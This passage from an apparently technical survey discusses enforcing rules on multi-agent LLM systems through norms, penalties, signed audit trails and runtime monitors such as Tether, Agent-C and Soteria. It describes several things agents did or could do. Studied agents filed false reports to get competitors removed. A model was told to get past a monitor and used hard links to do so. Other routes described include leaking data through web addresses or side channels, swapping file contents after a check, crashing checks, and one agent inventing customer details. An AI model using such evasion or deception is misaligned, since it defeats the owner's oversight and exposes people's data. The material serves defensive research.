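In their model, a norm is a set of forbidden steps, each of which belongs to one agent. If only some agents comply, only their forbidden steps disappear from the system. Let φ be the designer's objective and C a group of agents:

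- C is sufficient if φ holds whenever all of C comply, whether or not anyone else does.
- C is necessary if φ never holds unless all of C comply.
- The resilience of the norm is the largest k such that φ still holds whichever k agents ignore the norm.

In their example, four agents share one printer, two scanners and three PCs. Agent a needs the printer and a PC, b needs the printer and a scanner, c needs a scanner and a PC, and d needs only a scanner. Under the norm, an agent that holds everything it needs must release it all on its next turn. The objective is that every agent keeps getting everything it needs.

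If a ignores the norm, it can keep the printer forever and b never gets it. Agent b can do the same to a, so both are necessary. They are not sufficient, because c and d could keep both scanners, but adding either c or d to the group makes it sufficient. The resilience is 0, since a or b alone can defeat the norm. It rises to 1 if a leaves, and to 2 if all four agents are present but each needs only a PC. Spare resources can therefore make a norm more robust without any penalty. The example makes some other rules impossible to break, such as a ban on holding two scanners at once, and a malicious agent that could break those would do more damage.

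The same calculation shows how to strengthen the owner's rule. A norm that only forbids the Mailer from sending after a confidential read has resilience 0. Suppose a second norm forbids the Filer from opening a confidential file until the Mailer has irreversibly stopped, and each agent can see what the other has done. A forbidden send then requires both agents to misbehave, so the resilience is 1.

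Checking whether a group is sufficient is easy when the objective must hold in every run. Extra compliance only removes runs, so it is enough to check the case where nobody outside the group complies. That check may not be enough for objectives about what remains possible, because extra compliance may remove the run that made the objective true. Ågotnes and colleagues prove that the general problem is co-NP-complete, so a fast method for all cases is very unlikely.

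### When a penalty deters

If a norm's resilience is too low, the owner has to give agents a reason to comply. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (2018) reports a consensus that agents in open systems may decide to break a norm if they are better off accepting the penalty. By Lampson's comparison, preventing this requires the likely punishment to outweigh the gain.

Suppose the Mailer's operator gains g from a forbidden message and keeps the gain even if caught. The owner detects the violation with probability p and then charges a penalty s. On average the operator receives g − ps for violating the rule and nothing for complying, so the penalty deters a self-interested operator if

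ps > g

If the gain is $100 and the owner inspects one message in five at random, then p = 0.2 and the penalty must exceed $500. If the owner inspects only one in twenty, the penalty must exceed $2,000.

A penalty charged once per period may deter a single violation but be too small to deter many. Suppose the owner audits once a month and charges $600 if the audit finds anything. One forbidden message earns $100 but carries an expected charge of $120, so sending it is unprofitable. Ten messages earn $1,000, but the charge is still at most $600. The charge therefore has to grow with the number of violations.

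Mistakes also weaken deterrence. If the owner wrongly penalises a compliant operator with probability q, complying costs qs on average, and the condition becomes

(p − q)s > g

With p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, the penalty must exceed $1,000 instead of $500. If compliant and non-compliant operators are equally likely to be penalized, no penalty is large enough to deter anyone.

Even with perfect evidence, the condition fails or becomes impractical for several kinds of agent:

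- **An agent that values the harm itself.** If a rival would pay $10,000 to see the salaries leaked, the penalty must exceed $50,000 at p = 0.2. Slavkovik and colleagues describe a worse case, a driverless car that always speeds because its owner wants to show that fines don't matter to the rich. A larger fine makes the display more impressive.
- **An agent that can return under a new name.** If a new account costs $5 and the old one has no valuable reputation, the effective penalty is $5, however large the fine.
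- **An agent with nothing to lose.** An operator with $300 can't pay a $600 penalty. At p = 0.2 its expected loss is at most $60, so a gain of $100 is still worth taking.

A deposit helps when operators can switch to new names or leave their accounts empty. If operators must deposit $600 for each account before it can send anything, one that abandons an account loses the money. Like an entry fee, though, a deposit keeps out some honest operators, and it doesn't deter the rival with $10,000 to spend. It also works badly against hijacking, because if an attacker takes over an honest company's Mailer, the company, not the attacker, loses the deposit, although this gives the company a reason to secure its agent.

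*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) includes a theorem with a similar condition. If the expected cost of interventions exceeds the adversary's expected gain, the long-run share of compromised interactions stays strictly below one. This guarantee is weak because it allows a share of 99%. In the formal model, the cost is also what the supervisor spends, though the usual intervention is a deduction from the responsible agent's reward. In simulations with up to 10% Byzantine agents, the framework reduced violations in 96% of 324 settings, with a median reduction of 11.9%. The supervisor in these simulations could change what the learning agents were rewarded for, but the office assistant's owner can't do this to another company's Mailer.

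### Reports as a way to remove competitors

When nobody can watch every agent, detection depends partly on what agents report about one another. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested whether language-model agents would abuse such a system. Their agents competed in three simulated environments:

- **Social media marketing.** Each agent promotes a product and earns votes from 64 simulated users. The norms, adapted from Meta's advertising standards, forbid deceptive claims and discriminatory content, among other things.
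- **Chatbot competition.** Two agents answer the same request, and the one that more simulated users prefer earns a point. The norms come from OpenAI's usage policies and terms of use.
- **Fishing.** Agents share a lake and decide how much to catch. Overfishing can destroy the stock for everyone. The norms, based on a United Nations code, require sustainable fishing and honest reporting of catches.

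Each simulation lasted 15 rounds. Agents could report one another for violations, and an agent that the system removed earned nothing more.

Half the agents in every simulation were good and half were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made some of the bad agents by fine-tuning, or further training, on examples of bad advice and insecure code that had nothing to do with marketing, chatbots or fishing. They made others with three versions of a prompt. One told the agent to win at all costs, another hinted at misusing reports, and the most explicit told it to use reports as a weapon.

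At first, any reported agent was removed immediately. The fine-tuned bad agents broke the norms more often than good ones, although they were instructed to comply. In marketing and the chatbot competition, the bad agents also filed many false reports, and good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. In terms of the deterrence condition, q was close to p, so removal gave agents little reason to comply.

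In fishing, most of the fine-tuned agents' reports were accurate. Ye and Steinhardt conclude that the abuse is strategic, because removing any competitor helps a marketing agent, whereas a fishing agent gains most by removing those who deplete the lake. This is plausible, and only bad agents wrote in their reasoning about using reports to eliminate competitors. But every agent's catch is public in fishing, so accurate reports may also have been easier to make. Prompted bad agents filed false reports in fishing too, so many that the simulation collapsed within three rounds.

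Ye and Steinhardt used Qwen3-Next-80B for the main experiments and found the same pattern with GPT-OSS-120B, a model from a different family. Increasing the fine-tuning data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples led to more false reports, while adding competitors made no clear difference.

### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared the simple mechanism, which they call Naive, with four alternatives. In Checked, a small language model examines the reported agent's recent actions and removes the agent only if it finds a clear violation. False reports carry no penalty, so a bad agent can try again every round. Backfire adds a penalty by removing the reporter if the checking model rejects the report.

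RepVote and EscRepVote instead keep a reliability score for each reporter. Each report adds the reporter's score to a running total for the target, and the checking model examines the target once that total reaches 2/3. The system then updates the scores of everyone who contributed. A new agent's score is 2/3, so a single report from it can trigger a check.

RepVote uses the Beta estimate with α = 2 and β = 1. With v valid reports and f false ones, the score is

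(2 + v) / (3 + v + F)

where F = f. An asymmetric version multiplies each false report by a penalty factor k, so F = kf. In EscRepVote the penalty also escalates. The first false report counts k, the next 2k, and so on, which gives F = k(1 + 2 + … + f). With k = 3, two false reports make F equal to 2, 6 and 9 respectively:

| Reporter's history | Symmetric (RepVote) | Asymmetric | Escalating (EscRepVote) |
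|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 2 valid, 2 false | 4/7 = 0.57 | 4/11 = 0.36 | 4/14 = 0.29 |
| 10 valid, 10 false | 12/23 = 0.52 | 12/43 = 0.28 | 12/178 = 0.07 |

If half of an agent's reports continue to be false, its symmetric score approaches 0.5, its asymmetric score approaches 0.25, and its escalating score approaches zero.

The difference matters most for an attacker that files true reports to get away with false ones. Suppose it files 300 reports and wants to keep its score at 2/3 or above so that each report can trigger a check on its own. Ye and Steinhardt's formulas allow 100 of the 300 to be false under the symmetric rule, 42 under the asymmetric rule and 9 under the escalating rule.

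Like Salehi-Abari and White's rule, this score also penalizes honest agents, because it approaches zero for any agent whose reports are false at a constant rate, however low. An honest agent that is wrong 2% of the time would make 20 false reports in its first 1,000. Its score would then be 982/1,613, or about 0.61, which is too low for the agent to trigger a check alone. Simulations of 15 rounds are too short to show this effect.

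### Which mechanism worked best

Ye and Steinhardt tested the mechanisms in 12 settings, combining the three environments with the four kinds of bad agent. They tracked the share of violators and the share of compliant agents that each mechanism removed. A score of 1 means the mechanism did no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better. They did not test the asymmetric formula without escalation.

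| Mechanism | Effect of a report | Settings in first place | First or second | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Removes the target | 0 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Checked | Removes the target if a model confirms the violation | 2 | 3 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | As Checked, but removes the reporter if the model rejects the report | 5 | 6 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | Counts according to the reporter's record | 1 | 4 | 1.25 |
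| EscRepVote | As RepVote, with escalating penalties for false reports | 4 | 11 | 1.77 |

EscRepVote is the safest choice for a designer who doesn't know what kind of bad agent to expect. In 8 of the 12 settings, it also needed less checking than Checked, because reports from unreliable agents often triggered no check.

Backfire won five settings, more than any other mechanism, and in all five the prompt had hinted at or demanded the misuse of reports. It soon removes agents that constantly file false reports. But its score of 0.72 in the chatbot competition with fine-tuned agents was the lowest in the experiment. Backfire also removes an honest agent for one mistaken report, or for a correct report that the checking model wrongly rejects. The checking model had only 0.6 billion parameters, so a stronger one would probably make Backfire fairer, though each check would take more compute.

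Small differences between scores are weak evidence, because scores changed when Ye and Steinhardt repeated some settings with fewer runs. With the same penalty factor, EscRepVote scored 2.76 over eight runs and 3.40 over four in one setting, and 3.93 over eight and 3.13 over four in another. The low scores of Naive and the consistency of EscRepVote across settings are better evidence than any single comparison.

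The experiments also measured who was removed, not whether the remaining agents behaved better, so they don't establish deterrence. They used a language model, gpt-5-mini, to label which agents had really broken the norms. Its labels matched a stronger model's for 81% to 89% of agents, and it tended to miss violations more often than it invented them. The users were simulated, every agent was either good or bad, and no removed agent could return under a new name. The bad agents also didn't try to deceive the checking model, as a capable attacker would. The mathematical analysis covers a single reporter with a constant rate of false reports, and Ye and Steinhardt warn that adaptive or coordinated attackers may still defeat the escalating rule.

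### Signed records of who did what

When one agent reports another, the accused agent can dispute the report. Penalties would be fairer if agents left records that they could not later alter or deny. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) proposes such records for systems in which each agent does part of a task and passes the rest to another agent of its choice, and nobody sees the whole task.

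Their protocol relies on digital signatures and hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a message, and nobody can feasibly find two messages with the same one. The record grows with the task:

1. The user signs the task, a deadline and a list of the agents allowed to work on it.
2. An agent that receives the task does its part. It then signs a message containing its result, the remaining work, the name of the next agent and the hash of the previous message.
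3. The agent sends the whole chain of messages to the next agent, which checks it before accepting the work.
4. The last agent returns the chain to the user, who can pass it to an auditor.

If anyone alters, removes or reorders an earlier message, the hashes no longer match. The cryptography takes very little time compared with running the language models.

How precisely the auditor can assign blame depends on the evidence:

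| Evidence | Whom the auditor can blame |
|---|---|
| An agent signed two different messages for the same step of the same task | That agent |
| A signed message changes the user's deadline or list of allowed agents | The agent that signed it |
| An agent rejects a message because of an invalid signature or hash | The sender or the receiver |
| The task missed its deadline | The last agent known to have passed it on, or the agent meant to receive it |
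| The chain is valid but the outcome is bad | Whichever agent a language model names |

Suppose the Filer passes a task to the Mailer, and the Mailer rejects it because of an invalid signature. The Filer may have sent a bad message, or the Mailer may be lying about a good one. An auditor that didn't watch the exchange can prove only that at least one of them is malicious. If the owner fines both, it may fine an honest agent, which raises q in the deterrence condition. Laws and colleagues suggest tracking each agent's disputes over time, because a malicious agent will appear in many disputes while its honest neighbours have clean records elsewhere.

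Like a signed trust measurement, a signed message can be false. If the Mailer sends the salaries to an outsider over its own connection and leaves this out of its signed result, the chain is still valid. To detect that leak, the owner needs a record from something the Mailer doesn't control, such as a network gateway.

### How well the auditor identified attackers

Laws and colleagues tested 13 attacks on teams of four agents in which each agent held part of the information needed for a task. One malicious agent could make every task it handled fail by returning a false answer. Another attack was simply to ask an honest agent for its stored memories of earlier tasks, and agents running gpt-6.1-sol gave away 94% of the relevant ones.

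On average, the auditor's list of suspects included the attacker 98% of the time. Precision was 83%, mainly because the agents' own checks caught four of the 13 attacks during the task and left two suspects each time. For the other nine, a language model read the chain and named one agent. The model did worst when the attacker passed on a false intermediate result, naming the right agent in 83% of those cases.

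These figures are not enough to justify automatic penalties. The model was told that exactly one agent was malicious and that it had to name someone even if nobody looked guilty. Laws and colleagues defend this by arguing that a user would call the auditor only after something had gone wrong. But honest agents also make mistakes. With no attacker present, teams running gpt-6.1-sol answered 91% of tasks correctly, and teams running the smaller Qwen3.8-27B only 38%. If a user called this auditor after each of those wrong answers, it would accuse an honest agent every time. The study did not test the auditor on runs without an attacker, so its false accusation rate is unknown, and the owner needs that rate to set a penalty.

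### Collusion and the auditor's own honesty

The protocol's guarantees also assume that malicious agents do not collude. Suppose three colluding agents each receive a valid message from the honest Filer and claim that its signature is invalid. The Filer now appears in three disputes and each accuser in only one, so a score based on disputes would point to the Filer. Two colluding neighbours can also both sign a false account of the work that passed between them. The language model would be at a further disadvantage because it has instructions to look for a single attacker.

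Laws and colleagues assume a trusted auditor as well. The auditor needs the least trust when the evidence is cryptographic. It can't forge an agent's signature, and anyone with the agents' public keys can repeat the checks, provided each key belongs to the agent named. However, the auditor collects the agents' separate copies of the chain, so a dishonest auditor could suppress the copy that proves an agent signed two contradictory messages. The auditor also reads the contents of every task it audits, so in the office assistant's case it might see the salaries.

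Nobody can verify a language model's verdict the way they can verify a signature. The model also reads text that the suspects wrote, and none of the 13 attacks included instructions to the model in that text. An owner could reasonably attach automatic penalties to contradictory signed messages and treat the model's accusations as grounds for investigation.

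## Combining a proved policy, a trust assignment and a runtime monitor

The owner can use signed records to find out who leaked the salaries, but only after the leak. A monitor can prevent the leak if its policy is right, nothing can bypass or alter the monitor, and the components around it are sound. Proofs and a trust assignment can help ensure that these conditions hold.

### The argument in five premises

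Divide the system into a monitor, some trusted components and a group X of untrusted agents. The argument for combining proof, trust and enforcement has these premises:

1. The policy excludes the harm, meaning that no trace satisfying the policy contains it.
2. A monitor can uphold the policy by refusing or changing actions.
3. Every relevant action of an untrusted agent passes through the monitor.
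4. The monitor implements the policy, and no untrusted agent can alter it.
5. The components outside the monitor deserve the trust that the design places in them.

It follows that the untrusted agents can't cause the harm, however they behave. Suppose X attempts any sequence of actions. Every relevant action reaches the monitor, which lets through only those that keep the trace within the policy. X can't change the monitor, and the trusted components don't break the policy themselves. The resulting trace satisfies the policy, so it doesn't contain the harm. With G for the monitor, T for the trusted components and φ for the absence of the harm, the conclusion is

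T ‖ G ‖ X ⊨ φ, for every X that the adversary model permits

The argument doesn't depend on how X chooses its actions, so nobody has to verify X's internals. X may be a language model, a hijacked program or several colluding agents. The argument is valid, so its conclusion can be false only if a premise is false.

### The office assistant with no trusted agents

Suppose the harm is that salary data leaves the office over the network. The owner puts the Reader, the Filer and the Mailer on one machine, whose only network connection runs through a gateway on a separate small computer. Confidential files sit on a file server, also separate. The policy is

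□(release → □¬out)

Here "release" means that the server hands over a confidential file, and "out" means any outgoing traffic, including requests for web pages. When an agent asks for a confidential file:

1. The file server notifies the gateway.
2. The gateway stops all outgoing traffic and confirms that it has done so.
3. The file server releases the file.

This is the notice-and-reply protocol from the original design, but the owner's components carry it out instead of the Filer and the Mailer. A model checker can confirm that the gateway is never open after a release. No agent has salary data to send before the release, and nothing leaves after it, so the policy prevents the harm.

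All three agents may now be malicious. The Filer can pass the salaries to the Mailer, and the Mailer can pass them to the Reader, but none of them can get the data out. An outsider may notice that traffic has stopped and guess that someone opened a confidential file, but learns nothing about its contents.

The trust assignment lists what the owner still depends on. The file server must identify which files are confidential, notify the gateway and wait. The gateway must run the right program, and the agents' machine must have no other connection.

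The guarantee makes the assistant much less useful, because it can't fetch pages or send mail for the rest of the session. Before reopening the gateway, the owner must also erase the agents' memory and every file they have written. Otherwise an agent could copy the salaries into its notes and send them once the gateway reopens.

### A policy that leaves out the harm

If the policy is the original rule, which forbids only the Mailer's messages, the Reader can still leak the salaries in a web address even when the gateway enforces the policy perfectly.

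That gap is easy to see in a one-line rule, but realistic policies are longer. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) describes a coding-agent monitor whose policy has 24 rules and many exceptions. The paper states seven short goals, called invariants, and proves in Lean that the rules guarantee them on traces of any length.

One invariant is that secret data never enters the agent's working memory. Tether labels each file Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret, in rising order, and gives the agent's memory a label too. The main part of the proof is an induction on the number of actions:

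1. At the start, the memory's label is at most Sensitive.
2. Of the 11 kinds of action in the model, only reading a resource and receiving network data can raise the memory's label. The new label is the higher of the old one and the source's.
3. The policy refuses both actions when the source is Secret.
4. If the label is at most Sensitive before a permitted action, it is therefore at most Sensitive afterwards.

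A copy of a secret file inherits the file's label, so copying it to a new name doesn't get around the policy. Other invariants keep secret data on the local network and stop an agent from gaining administrator privileges once it has seen sensitive or untrusted data. A language model writes the proofs and Lean checks them. If an invariant is false, the language model looks for a trace that violates it, so that the policy's author can see what to fix.

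A person can review seven goals more easily than 24 rules, but the goals can also omit a harm. For example, an agent might insert malicious code into a file it has permission to edit, without moving any data it shouldn't. Sistla and colleagues found that 28.2% of the runs they examined in one benchmark and 22.1% in another required a judgement about content that no formal monitor can make.

### Actions that the monitor can't refuse in time

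The second premise fails if another company runs the Mailer and the owner sees only copies of messages already sent. It also fails for liveness properties, which a halting monitor can't enforce.

An owner can sometimes make more actions refusable by delaying their effects. This matters for coding agents, because one command may start a program that touches any number of files. Tether therefore tries each command out before letting it take effect:

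1. It runs the command on a temporary layer over the file system and holds its network requests at a proxy.
2. It records the program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system, and infers from them which files and network addresses the command used.
3. It checks these inferred actions against the policy.
4. If the policy permits them, Tether makes the file changes permanent and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards them.

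For example, an agent uploads a harmless status report to a website, copies a sensitive inventory into the report, and uploads the report again. Tether allows the first upload and refuses the second, although the two commands are identical. A filter that looked only at each command's text would have to treat them alike.

### Routes around the monitor

The office gateway cannot stop the Filer from leaking salary data if somebody has left a wireless card in the agents' machine. The Filer can open the salary file, wait for the gateway to close and send the data over the wireless link.

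An ordinary computer has many such routes. Programs can exchange data through shared memory without making the system calls that Tether traces, so Tether blocks access to shared memory. A program that keeps running in the background may act after tracing has stopped, and Tether cannot trace which rows a database moves from one table to another. The owner can forbid background programs and databases, but many legitimate tasks need them.

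Tether blocked all 344 attacks in the test, but Sistla and colleagues counted only runs in which every action took place in the foreground and was of a kind that Tether models. For such runs, the result is strong evidence that the policy and the tracing work together.

### A faulty or altered monitor

A malicious Reader could look for a bug in the gateway's software and use it to reopen the connection. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that the strongest current models could compromise a hardened company network in simulation, without human help and with nobody defending it. This is a good reason to keep the monitor small enough to prove correct. The office gateway stores one fact and either passes traffic or drops it, so there is little in it to attack or verify.

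The proofs cover only part of Tether. The policy that Lean verifies is also the program that makes the decisions, so there is no separate implementation that could differ from the verified policy. The step that infers actions from system calls has no proof. Sistla and colleagues tested it by generating random chains of file operations, carrying out each operation by a randomly chosen method, and comparing the monitor's verdict with the correct one.

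They also told a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, to get past the monitor. The model made up to 15 attempts at each of ten tasks, with many commands per attempt. It succeeded 40% of the time against the first version of Tether and never against the third. One gap it exposed was that the tracing missed hard links, which give a file a second name. A bug like this has a definite cause, and a programmer can fix it permanently. However, a second model discarded any action outside Tether's scope, so the test did not cover attempts to go around the monitor. Ten tasks and one attacking model are also too few to show that a stronger attacker would fail.

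The alternative is to let a language model act as the monitor. Sistla and colleagues ran the same recordings through Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which Claude Sonnet 5 judged each command:

| Monitor | Attacks caught (of 344) | Harmless runs wrongly stopped (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

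Given the same policy, the language model raised slightly fewer false alarms but missed 37 attacks. It applied the list of permitted network addresses inconsistently and couldn't tell from a command what a script would do. The comparison favours Tether somewhat, because its designers refined the policy using runs from these benchmarks.

### Whether the trust only moves

One objection to the last premise is that the owner no longer has to trust the Mailer but now has to trust a gateway and a file server. Proving those correct requires a proof checker, which must also be trusted, and so on. If the file server lists the salary file as routine, it releases the file without notifying the gateway, so the salaries leak even though every proof is still valid.

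Tether's own list of trusted components includes the operating system kernel, the tracing tool, the temporary file layer, the network proxy, the program that infers actions, and Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime. People also have to label the sensitive files for each task.

The objection is right that the owner must still trust something, but the owner can choose which components to trust, and some are much better choices than others. A persuasive web page may change what the Reader does, whereas the gateway doesn't interpret web pages. The owner can also inspect the gateway's program, test it and keep it unchanged for years. In practice, the regress ends at components whose failure the owner is prepared to risk, which is what "accepted dependence" means.

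This reply works better for the office gateway than for Tether. An operating-system kernel is a large program, and Sistla and colleagues exclude attacks on it from their guarantee. To guard against a capable attacker, the owner should put the last gate on a separate machine, so that taking over the agents' computer doesn't open the gate.

### Whether blocking leaves useful work

The five premises don't guarantee that the assistant gets anything done. A gateway that never opens would satisfy them all.

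The most discouraging evidence comes from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tested two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench. In some runs, a second call to the same model reviewed each proposed action and could send it back for revision. With GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, the reviewer stopped 94.1% of non-compliant proposals. Yet in most settings, under 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly.

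Dantas and colleagues call this the most consequential empirical finding in their survey, and attribute it to agents finding other unsafe routes. They also warn that it rests on one study that nobody has replicated. The detailed results don't show that blocking caused the low figures. This table gives the share of tasks completed correctly without any violation:

| Model and tasks | No reviewer | Reviewer | Reviewer given the policy |
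|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 4.4% | 2.9% |

The models almost never completed a task safely even when nothing blocked them. Many of their successes depended on invented customer details. In one case a customer declined to give identifying information, so the agent tried "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the system granted it access.

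The reviewer was also far from a sound monitor. It was a fallible language model, and after three refusals in a row the system accepted the agent's last proposal anyway, although this happened in only 28 runs. The study does show that small models recover badly from refusals. Only 6% to 26% of runs with a refusal went on to complete the task, safely or not. Reviewing also at least doubled the number of tokens processed.

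In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) obtained much better results on the same benchmark with Agent-C. The developer writes the policy in a formal language. Before each tool call, a logic solver checks whether the run could still satisfy the policy if the call went ahead. If not, Agent-C withholds the call and has the model generate another.

With GPT-5, conformance to the policy rose from 83.7% to 100%, and utility rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. Utility here counts only tasks the agent completed without breaking the policy. The overall conformance figures include 34 adversarial tasks. On ordinary tasks, utility rose from 71.0% to 73.6% in the retail domain and from 38.0% to 42.8% in the airline domain.

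GPT-5 is much stronger than the models in the other study, and completed most retail tasks compliantly even without a monitor. But model strength can't fully explain the gap between the two studies, because Qwen3-8B, which is smaller than both GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, went from 11.3% to 42.1% on retail tasks with Agent-C. The studies also define a violation differently, so the gap between them doesn't measure the monitor's effect.

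### Offering a permitted alternative

One plausible explanation is that after refusing a call, Agent-C has the model generate another, up to a limit, until one complies. With Qwen3-8B on retail tasks, utility was 42.1% when Agent-C could back up and regenerate part of a call, and 36.5% when it had to start the call again. Conformance was 100% in both cases.

A refusal that gives a reason may be enough. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) added four fixed checks to the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The benchmark's booking system accepts forbidden changes, such as cancelling a reservation that the rules protect, and the task then fails because the database is wrong. The checks block such changes and return the reason to the agent. The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% with GPT-4o-mini, and a repeat with three times as many runs gave almost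 the same gain. With GPT-5.2 it rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but that experiment was not repeated.

Blocking can therefore help an agent finish its work when the forbidden action would itself have ruined the task. But Reddy and colleagues didn't compare refusals that gave reasons with refusals that didn't, and on one task the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five times. One check was right in all 161 of its refusals and produced nearly all the gain, while another was right in only 2 of 42. The checks also let an action through if they crash, so an attacker could get past a check by crashing it.

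Soteria, a system by He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, goes further and prepares the permitted steps in advance:

1. The language model writes a plan as a graph of steps, with conditions for moving from one step to the next.
2. A program verifier checks that every tool call is valid, that the plan can't get stuck and that every path through it obeys the policy. If a check fails, the model can repair the plan, up to eight times.
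3. The model carries out the task with the plan as a guide, while a monitor blocks any call that would break the policy.
4. After a block, the model consults the plan for a step that it may take instead.

For example, a plan to cancel a booking may omit the required check that the passenger hasn't already flown. The verifier rejects the plan before the agent acts on the booking.

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models. The table gives the range across models. The middle column uses each model's best result with any of three other guardrails or with none. Success again means completing the task without a violation.

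| Tasks | Best alternative | Soteria |
|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | 30.0–56.0% | 60.0–88.0% |
| Retail (114) | 20.2–46.5% | 35.1–90.4% |
| Toolathlon, long tasks with files and documents (43) | 2.3–11.6% | 9.3–18.6% |

Soteria had no violations in any setting. This result is almost guaranteed, because the monitor blocks anything that breaks the formal rules. He and colleagues corrected some of those rules and added others while auditing the results.

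Soteria still reduced task completion on the longest tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of the Toolathlon tasks with no guardrail, including completions with violations, and 18.6% with Soteria. Planning also raises costs when a conversation requires a new plan at every turn. An airline task with the same model cost about $0.80 instead of $0.32.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the permitted alternatives. On airline tasks with Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate was 32% with an unverified plan. Verifying the plan left it at 32%, building plans from reusable parts raised it to 38%, and adding the monitor raised it to 62%. The monitor turned completions that broke the rules into ones that obeyed them, so the agent evidently recovered from refusals. But no run used the monitor without a plan, so the results don't show whether that recovery required the plan. The evidence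 fits the idea that agents need a permitted next step, but a direct test would keep the monitor fixed and vary only what the agent receives after a refusal.

Such guidance helps an honest agent that has made a mistake. A malicious Mailer can ignore the plan, and then only the monitor protects the owner. Some of Soteria's rules require a later action, such as reading a file back after writing it. The verifier can confirm that the plan includes that step, but nothing can make a malicious agent take it.

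### Tests with several agents and adaptive attackers

None of these studies tested the complete argument on a system like the office assistant. The one study here with several malicious agents, *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026), evaluates a different defence, SecMAS. In its setting, a manager sends the same subtask to a group of agents and must choose among their answers. Colluding attackers refine their answers by practising on a copy of the system. SecMAS picks the answer closest in meaning to a large enough subset of the others. It withstood all the attacks tested, including some designed against it, but it relies on most of the group being honest. It also only chooses between answers and doesn't control actions.

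| Study | Defence | Agents | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sah and colleagues | Language-model reviewer | One | None |
| Reddy and colleagues | Fixed checks | One | None, apart from a customer who lies |
| Kamath and colleagues | Formal policy and solver | One | 34 scripted tasks |
| He and colleagues | Verified plan and monitor | One | None in the main results |
| Sistla and colleagues | Proved policy and sandbox | One | Recorded attacks, and an adaptive attacker on ten tasks |
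| Wang and colleagues | Choice among answers | Several | Colluding and adaptive |

Additional malicious agents do not change the five-premise argument in principle, because X already includes all of them acting together, but they make the premises harder to satisfy in practice. For instance, Agent-C assumes that no other process changes the tools' data while it works. With two agents, the Filer might replace the contents of a file with the salaries after the monitor has confirmed that it contains only meeting notes and before the Mailer sends it. To prevent this, the monitor has to lock the file or send the exact copy that it checked. Labels must also follow data from one agent to another, and Sistla and colleagues leave multi-agent systems to future work.

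### When nobody owns the monitor

The office assistant has one owner, who can require all traffic to go through a gateway. When agents belong to different companies, there may be no one with that authority. Each company controls its own machines and may refuse to route its traffic through anyone else's. Current agent protocols often don't say who is responsible for what happens between agents. Wang and colleagues allow for different owners in their threat model, in which a malicious party may control every agent it administers.

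A partial solution is for each company to monitor its own boundary. If another company runs the Mailer, the owner can treat handing data to the Mailer as an outgoing action. The gateway then stands between the owner's agents and the Mailer, so the argument again covers everything that leaves the owner's side. This works without anyone else's cooperation, even if the Mailer is malicious.

This protects data that never needs to leave. Where several companies need joint control, each can run its own copy of the monitor. Suppose four companies encrypt a file so that opening it takes pieces of the key from any three of them, and each company releases its piece only when its copy of the monitor approves. One dishonest company can then neither open the file alone nor stop the other three from opening it. The numbers are the same as in Byzantine agreement with one traitor among four participants.

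Joint control of the key doesn't restrict what a party does with the file after opening it. A payroll company has to see the salaries to do its job, and once they are on its own machines, the owner's monitor can't stop the company from sharing them. The owner has to rely on contracts and penalties against that risk.
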